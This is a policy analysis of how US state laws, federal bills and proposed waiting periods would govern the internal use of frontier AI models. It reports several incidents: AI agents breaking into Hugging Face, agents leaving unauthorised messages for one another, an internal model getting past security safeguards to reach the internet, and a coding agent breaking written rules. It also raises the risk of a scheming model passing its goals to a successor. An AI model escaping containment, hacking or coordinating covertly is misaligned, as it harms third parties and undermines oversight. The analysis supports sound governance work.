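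An audit could establish whether a company had carried out the review it promised before extensive internal use, and whether it had sent its summaries. But the auditor measures the company against the company's own framework, so a 24-hour review would pass if that was what the framework promised. The audit doesn't cover the reporting of incidents to the state, which falls under a separate section of the law, though the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedure for identifying and handling incidents. The state receives a redacted report, and even if it asks for access, the company may keep its redactions. The auditor may therefore know much more than the officials who are supposed to act on the findings.

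Employees can report information that no audit covers. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed agents leaving messages for one another might not qualify, though general whistleblower law would still protect reports of legal violations. New York's RAISE Act contains no equivalent protections.

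*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, assesses California's approach more favourably. It argues that legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by making companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, and gives government a role in verifying their claims.

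That is a good defence of leaving the first frameworks flexible, but it works less well for internal use, where California's law lets officials receive a summary but doesn't let them inspect the model or demand the tests behind the summary. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that the law is only a first step. They write that California needs stronger outside assessment and enough information about serious incidents, and must also respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in how the law develops. One now works at the emergency office that receives the summaries, another works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, works at OpenAI.

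By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It could propose replacing the revenue test with one that covers a well-funded company that sells nothing. Its mandate doesn't cover the meaning of "extensively" or the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to address those themselves.

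## Federal proposals: release, use or company as the trigger

While the states were writing their laws, members of Congress proposed competing national rules. The proposals differ in what triggers a duty, which might be the size of the company or an event such as the start of a model's training, its first use by staff or its release to customers.

| Proposal | What makes its main rules apply | What is public |
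|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Steps to start training a very large model, with a separate ban at release | Bill text |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer's size, but only for very large models | Bill text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Development | Bill text and sponsors' summaries |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Unsettled, though the power to block a model applies at release | Press reports only |
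| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The developer's size, plus a serious near-term risk for a court order | Press and law-firm accounts only |

### The 2025 Senate bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those who have only taken steps to start the training run. These developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they release the system.

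The bill's ban does depend on release. A developer that has not met these duties may not "deploy" an advanced system, meaning release it, sell it or otherwise give access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper pointed out that a model only employees can access never leaves that custody, so the ban can't apply to it, however capable it becomes.

Officials would still have leverage beyond the ban. The bill also imposes a fine of at least $1 million for each day that a developer fails to take part or to supply what the department requests, whether or not it releases anything. Over the 42 days that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview in-house, the minimum fine would come to $42 million. The ban also depends on the developer's compliance as a whole, so a company that refused to cooperate over one in-house model could arguably lose the right to release its others. Losing that right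 would hurt a company that depends on selling models, but it would not affect a company that sells none.

The more serious weakness is that companies don't have to tell the department about a new in-house model, so officials might not know what to ask for. A developer also complies just by taking part in the tests, whatever the results. The department could report risks and recommend ways to contain them, but it couldn't stop a company from using a model that had done badly.

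### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) published a draft on AI policy, which they later split into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), before the U.S. Congress since July, contains the rules for the most capable models. It defines "deploy" much as the state laws do and requires a public report on each model at release, but most of its other duties depend on the developer's size.

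A "large" developer is one that, over the past 36 months, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and send the Commerce Department quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an outside organisation, licensed by the department, to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. While the Illinois audit only checks whether a company keeps its own promises, the federal assessors would apply a common standard, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill expressly extends their work to internal use.

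The framework must cover any decision to use a model internally, whereas the state laws cover only decisions to use one "extensively". Loss of control must be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have been reportable, provided that OpenAI's prototype passed the compute threshold. The unauthorised messages that responders found in June 2026 are harder to classify, because the bill doesn't define loss of control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for added language on containing models.

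The assessors must report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that new capabilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. This deals with outdated tests better than any of the state laws, as long as the assessor learns of the change. A "substantial modification" can also prompt an extra assessment, but the bill defines that as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, so months of reinforcement learning on an in-house model might not count.

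The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. An order would cover later versions of the model, including those changed by reinforcement learning, and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would not automatically cover a successor whose training code the model had written, since the successor isn't trained on that code. The Secretary could add the successor by name, but would first have to know about it.

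Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The wording may already allow this. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale as in the state laws. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, so the sponsors would do better to clarify the definition in the text.

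### Who could stop a model

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's private draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model's release or use. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first and the courts mostly review the final order afterwards.

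Whether the draft covers internal deployment depends largely on whether "use" includes use by the developer's own staff, which public accounts don't make clear. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* mentions only a power to block release and quotes a company spokesperson on blocking or deterring "dangerous deployments". Baker Botts notes that the draft borrows language from California's laws. If it borrows California's definition of "deploy", a rule about deployments would exclude in-house models, but a rule about use would probably include them.

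Baker Botts also points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on the scale the draft requires. But a risk of such harm is enough, so the department could act before any harm occurred. It would have to convince a judge, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Registered outside evaluators would help, because they would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours.

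In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report, based on aides and others close to the talks, that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The design duty could apply long before release, but the power to block release would not stop the developer's staff from using the model. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

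The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals with control after something goes wrong. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action. This ability would be as useful inside the company as after release. But a company has to notice a problem before it can shut a model down, and OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

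### Restricting development itself

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would intervene earliest. It would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". That would include in-house models. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

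A ban on development avoids disputes over what counts as deployment but creates a harder problem, because a developer must be able to tell during training that it is building something illegal. Accounts of what the ban would cover vary. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers to AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. The ban might already apply to models at Anthropic and OpenAI if one such ability were enough, but if a model had to have all of them, a company could make its models much more capable before breaking the law.

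Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Officials would struggle to apply such a rule today. Even after about eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's records, METR gave only a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

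### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should choose whom to regulate by looking mainly at the company. Such a law would cover OpenAI, where Ball now works. They leave open how strict the duties should be.

Its criticism of obligations tied to individual models starts with SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At about that time OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because ordinary models cross it as computing gets cheaper. Regulators with few experts then spend their time on systems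 that are no longer at the frontier.

The total can be hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count the computing power it used to generate training data, or count work twice when a failed run restarts from a checkpoint. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in California but not in New York. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold, and officials would have a reason to audit every training run.

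AI-assisted research adds a more serious problem. Suppose a company trains model A with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it in-house to discover a more efficient training method. With that method, it trains an equally capable model B using 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Only model A is above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would not fully solve this, although its first test is company size. Its framework, summaries of internal use and emergency orders all concern "frontier models", and model B isn't one. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

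Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power. Once a company crossed that line, its duties would cover its activities as a whole, including how it protects research secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. If a developer qualified on 1 January and gave staff a new model on 24 February, its next report would have to cover that model, however much computing power went into it. Nobody would have to decide whether giving the model to staff counted as deployment, testing or research, because the company's duties would already apply.

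Using the company as the trigger establishes who owes a duty, but not when the company must act on a particular model. A quarterly report could still arrive weeks after staff had started using the model. A rule that required a test or a notice before staff got access would have to define when access begins, which would raise the same questions about early checkpoints and small experiments. A company trigger therefore works best for continuing duties such as monitoring, security and incident reporting. If the aim is to examine a model before anyone relies on it, a separate rule triggered by the model is also needed.

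### Where to draw the line

Even proposals that use the company as the trigger cover very different companies. The June draft covered developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, and developers must meet both to be covered. Anthropic's June policy framework, the basis for its draft bill, requires either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The table applies these tests to three hypothetical developers whose finances have been steady for three years and whose models are large enough to qualify.

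| Developer's yearly finances | June draft | FRONTIER Act ("large") | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $3 billion of AI spending | No | No | Yes |
| $600 million of AI revenue, $200 million of AI spending | Yes | No | Yes |
| $100 million of AI revenue, $400 million of AI spending | No | Yes | No |

The first developer is the well-funded research company that most state duties miss, and only Anthropic's test covers it. The FRONTIER Act might cover such a company by accident. The bill doesn't say whether interest counts as revenue, and if it does, interest on investors' money could push the company past $50 million. Replacing "both" with "either" in the bill would be a simpler way to cover it. Even without that change, the bill's rules on incident reports and emergency orders would apply to the company, because they cover every frontier developer.

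Small developers with capable models are harder for any spending test to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on the fact that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which limits the field to between five and ten American firms, but that could change. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A small firm that started from someone else's published base model could make a similar improvement while spending far less than the threshold.

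A spending test fits the concern about AI speeding up research inside companies better than the concern about misuse. It would miss a small firm with a model that is good at hacking, though such a firm could do serious damage. But the same firm could hardly run thousands of agents on its own research, so rapid, hidden progress is less likely there.

The effect on ordinary research depends on what the duty requires. If a developer creates 200 experimental checkpoints in a quarter and must spend three days testing each one, it needs 600 days of testers' time. A single quarterly report on the company's safeguards avoids most of that work, but may include little about the one checkpoint that turned out to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also appeals to its sponsors partly because it spares smaller firms. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan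 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

### The case against new federal duties

President Trump opposes broad new controls because he thinks they would stifle growth. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before public release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. Voluntary arrangements have advantages while the technology is changing quickly. Officials and companies can revise a test in weeks, and companies may speak more freely when an admission can't lead to a fine.

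A bipartisan House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, takes the same approach to in-house research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask developers how much AI-assisted work they complete without human review. That is close to what officials most need to know, but one sponsor's office stresses that participation would stay voluntary, so a company with an alarming answer could decline to give it.

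A more technical objection is that nobody yet knows how to do what the stricter proposals require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one federal plan because its main requirements depend on tests, measures of loss of control and self-improvement, and qualified assessors, none of which exist yet. Developing them would take years. Without them, a regulator would either approve models on weak evidence or hold models back for no good reason.

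Licensing each model would also require many more experts. If five developers each produced one substantially new version a month, and each review took six weeks, about seven reviews would be under way at any time. Reviewing every checkpoint that staff use would multiply that number. If the agency fell behind, it would have to let the queue grow or review models superficially.

These are strong reasons not to require a licence for every in-house model, but much weaker reasons not to require reporting. Even without an agreed measure of self-improvement, a company can report who has access to a model, what permissions the model has and which incidents have occurred. The FRONTIER Act also allows for the shortage of assessors by giving existing very large developers a year from the date the first assessor with capacity is licensed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal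 Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself until a private market develops, though that would bring back the staffing problem.

Some people who want stricter rules also object to the bills, because federal law could displace stronger state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework so far but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Its rules on internal use are stronger than those in state laws, so limiting state powers in exchange might be worthwhile now, but states could no longer respond first if another gap appeared.

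CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. This helps to explain why so many proposals start with modest duties, such as plans and reports, but it doesn't show that those duties are enough.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

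Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. A ban on advanced development is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029, while reporting and audit requirements, which have some Republican support, have a better chance.

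Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen incident reporting, add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and override only state laws that are less strict. The disclosure and audit duties would apply to AI-assisted research, and could begin before the resulting model had crossed a compute threshold or reached customers.

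## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model for specified internal purposes. It would slow AI-assisted research directly. If Congress only required companies to disclose that research, officials would learn how much each model was helping to build the next, but the work could continue at the same speed. Recent proposals for waiting periods range from 10 days to nine months.

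A delay before a new model does AI research might matter more than one before release, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. A scheming model that did AI research could build its own goals into its successor, which might be capable enough to appear safe in any test before release. Delaying only the release also widens the gap between the models that companies use and the ones the public knows about. The post therefore advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

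### The designs

The AI Futures Project has suggested the strictest rule, under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research. Companies could use newer models for other work. Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview on 24 February, so under this rule they could have started using it for AI research around 24 November, more than five months after the public got a related model. That order would fit the recommendation in *Beware delaying public deployment* that companies release models that can automate AI research before using them for it.

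*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a forum post published on 11 November, proposes a more detailed design. A developer would save checkpoints throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. For a set number of days after that, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Legislators would start with 10 days and might raise the number to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear in very long tasks or among large groups of agents.

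Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next stage of training too, but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Training methods would also keep improving during such a pause, so the eventual run could produce a bigger jump in capabilities.

The rule would cover a model family as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level would exempt harmless models. In an emergency, the auditor could clear one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model that was already causing damage. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

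Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most prominent proposal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. One of his five principles for legislation is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He expects it to keep people involved in development and give them time for more safety tests and better security.

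Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models during the first 14 days after training it. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. The article also says the proposed legal limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee yet.

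| Question | AI Futures Project | annawang | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the wait? | Nine months | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days by law; 14 at Anthropic for now |
| What starts the clock? | Training | Filing a checkpoint's hash | At Anthropic, the end of training |
| What may the model not do? | AI research | Any internal work except safety testing | Research to make future models more capable |
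| What is exempt? | All other work | Safety testing, the model's own further training, emergencies | Alignment, security and safety work |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | An auditor | Perhaps an evaluator inside the company; no announced check of the 14 days |

annawang's rule blocks the most work, so it is the easiest to check and the most expensive to follow. It may also delay the discovery of some problems. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by using the model for ordinary work, after a review had missed it. Under annawang's rule, that work could start only when the wait was over. Under Amodei's, staff could use a new model for customer software or office tasks straight away, and might notice reckless behaviour before the model had any part in building its successor.

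None of these rules would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because they would all allow tests of hacking ability during the waiting period. A company would still have to contain its models securely while testing them.

### When a model counts as trained

A rule that counts from the end of training must define when training ends, which is difficult because of post-training. A company might finish pretraining in January and run a long stage of reinforcement learning in September. If the nine months run from the end of pretraining, staff could use the model for AI research in October, with all the abilities it gained only weeks earlier. Those gains can be as large as the ones in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, so more of the model's ability could escape the waiting period than be subject to it. But if any further training restarts the nine months, a company could not retrain an eligible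 model to correct a fault without losing its use for AI research for another nine months.

Anthropic's 14-day period raises a similar question about which version of a model starts the wait. Staff worked with several versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still changing the model's training. If the period starts only when the final version is ready, the rule may not restrict research with earlier versions. If it starts with the first usable version, later and stronger ones may have no wait.

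Filing a hash for each checkpoint gives every version its own date. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the auditor could also confirm that staff were using the version the company had tested. A record of hashes would have exposed the mismatch between the Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI first tested and the one Anthropic's partners received. But a hash doesn't show what a model can do, and the auditor would see only the checkpoints the company chose to file.

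With a 10-day wait and a new filing every week, staff would always have a version between 10 and 17 days old, so they would be slightly behind but never have to stop work. The delay would also apply to safety fixes. If a company corrected a dangerous behavior in a model, staff would have to use the faulty version for another 10 days or do without the model, unless the auditor treated the fault as an emergency. A faster procedure for small fixes would help, as long as the auditor could check that they were small.

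### How much a wait would slow progress

A hypothetical company finishes a new model every 45 days, and each model does the research needed for the next. The company completes about 8.1 generations a year. If every model has to wait 14 days before it starts research, a generation takes 59 days and the company completes 6.2 a year. A 60-day wait reduces this to 3.5 a year, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 2.7.

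This overstates the effect because the company's researchers would keep working during the wait, and older models that had finished their own waits could help them. A second estimate assumes that, at any time, the previous generation works 80 per cent as fast as the newest, the one before that 64 per cent, and so on. During a 14-day wait, the previous model does 11.2 days' worth of the work. The new model then does the remaining 33.8, so the generation takes 47.8 days. During longer waits, the company has to rely on models two or more generations old.

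| Wait | Generations a year if only the newest model can help | Generations a year if older models help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 days | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 14 days | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 60 days | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 90 days | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Nine months | 1.1 | 4.1 |

On the second estimate, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces its pace by about 6 per cent. That is a small reduction, though Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The result depends heavily on how much better each model is at research than the one before. If the previous generation worked only half as fast as the newest, a 14-day wait would cut the number to 7.0 a year.

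A fixed wait also takes up a larger share of the time between generations as development speeds up. By the first estimate, a 14-day wait would slow a company that needs 180 days per generation by about 7 per cent, and one that needs 45 days by about 24 per cent. This supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, because the rule would slow development only a little at a moderate pace, but much more if self-improvement began to accelerate out of control.

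Some critics want a limit that does not expire. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts thought Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders have proposed. A waiting period alone does not prevent such advances, because the company may use the model when the period ends, whatever the tests have found. Amodei's other principles would partly address this by adding independent tests, government power to block a model that fails them, and safety standards that a company must meet before it advances its models further.

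### What counts as AI research

Any rule that blocks only AI research has to distinguish it from a company's other work. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to make the software that runs Claude more efficient. Customers would get cheaper answers, but the next round of reinforcement learning would also go faster, because much of that training consists of running the model. annawang's rule avoids this problem by blocking everything except safety tests. The AI Futures Project and Amodei would have to decide how to treat this case and many others.

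Safety research is even harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. If a new model helped build a scoring program that no longer rewarded cheating, the next model would be more honest and probably also more capable, because it would have to learn to do the task. A company could in good faith call that project safety work, but it could also apply the label to less deserving projects. The *Tech Trenches* article objects that Anthropic currently decides for itself what counts as safety research.

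Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. The evaluator would need to see research plans and code, which companies are reluctant to show. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have given embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's agents also do so much work that nobody could read more than a tiny part of it.

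Software could take over most of the checking. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes its author's coding agents, which run under written rules. One agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters, and the paper concludes that written rules amount to requests, while controls built into code are binding. A company could likewise set its computing system to block a new model from every job until the waiting period ended, unless someone had approved an exception. The evaluator would then read a few hundred requests for exceptions instead of sampling the agents' actions. Staff could still misdescribe a project, but they would have to do so in writing before the job ran.

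Companies could also dispute whether a model is covered. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause" as an aim. annawang would compare each new model with the last one to complete its wait, which would at least prevent a company from avoiding the rule through many small steps. If 5 points on an index counted as a substantial gain and each new version added 3, the second version would be covered because the total gain would be 6 points.

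Under annawang's proposal, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty of an unspecified size. The size matters because a company might accept a small fine to get a 90-day head start. Zvi expects companies to game the risk reports that Amodei also wants. He says Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. Legislators could reduce disputes over exemptions by covering every new model from a large developer unless the developer showed that it was no more capable than its previous model.

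### A company that waits alone

Amodei recommends a wait of at least 60 days for everyone but has adopted 14 days for Anthropic. Global News attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The 45-day example shows why a company would hesitate to wait longer on its own. If older models help, a company that waits 14 days falls half a generation behind an identical rival in a year, and one that waits 60 days falls 1.7 generations behind.

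In the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Amodei says the company has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

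Outsiders can't verify most of this. The *Tech Trenches* article notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company decides when its preparations are good enough. But the prospectus also mentioned the postponement, and a false statement there could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

Amodei hopes rivals will copy good practices because recruits and customers reward companies that adopt them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators. A waiting period is harder to spread this way, because a company gains more from skipping it when its rivals observe it. A law would remove that advantage among the companies it covered. It could also protect them from newcomers, because a firm trying to reach the frontier would have to wait just as long with far less money. annawang's minimum capability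 level would exempt such a firm only in its early stages.

### Whether China would catch up

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A waiting period is much milder than a moratorium, but it too would slow only American developers.

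ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how a slowdown would affect the American lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the gap should be about 13 months, because the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

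The *ChinaTalk* article describes other benefits of following a leader, such as buying training data cheaply once it is a few months old. It calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes that restrictions such as limiting the use of AI in AI research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

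The 45-day example can test that conclusion under the pessimistic assumption that Chinese developers keep their present pace while American ones wait 60 days. If only the newest models matter, American progress falls by 57 per cent, and a 6.5-month lead disappears in about 11 months. If older models also help, progress falls by 21 per cent, and the lead lasts about two and a half years. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe if each model improves only modestly on the last, but much less safe if the improvements are large.

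Several inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the *ChinaTalk* article adds about two months to the American lead, bringing it to nine. American companies would then have more to lose. But if the difference in computing power alone would produce a 13-month gap, drafting shortens it by only about four months, not 6.5. Chinese developers would therefore depend less on American progress and slow down less when it slowed.

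The 13-month figure also assumes that more computing power will keep producing the same gains as before. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months. If Chinese companies narrowed the ratio from 16 to 8, they would gain about as much as a 60-day American waiting period would give them over 16 months, on the more favourable estimate. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, could therefore affect the lead more than a short waiting period would.

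IFP had little evidence for its estimate of distillation, and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same lag of six and a half months and the same ratio of computing power, so the two sets of figures may come from the same research. New defences could also reduce distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data taken by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

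The *Global Times* article cites Stanford's AI Index for a much narrower gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. That figure is a difference in performance and doesn't convert into months. Two models can score almost the same on an easy benchmark even if one is far better at difficult research.

ChinaTalk finds that holding models back from release would preserve the American lead, and might even widen it, because Chinese companies would have no new models to learn from. That result does not carry over to waiting periods, which restrict what a developer does with its own model and need not delay the release. With a nine-month wait, an American company might sell a model that its own researchers could not yet use. Chinese developers can buy access to Claude through resellers abroad, so they might use such a model for AI research before the company's own researchers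 can. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that early release helps competitors in this way, but guesses that the benefits are greater. It also notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

China is unlikely to adopt a matching rule soon. China Daily called Amodei's September appeal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, says on the podcast that the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously and plans a lot of regulation, but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change China's approach to releasing open models.

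### Waiting for a date or for evidence

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, and it has called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out.

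A pause of this kind restricts more than a waiting period does, because it stops the training that adds new abilities. But it starts only when the company has noticed a problem. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and let the tests continue. A waiting period applies to every covered model, including those that seem to behave well.

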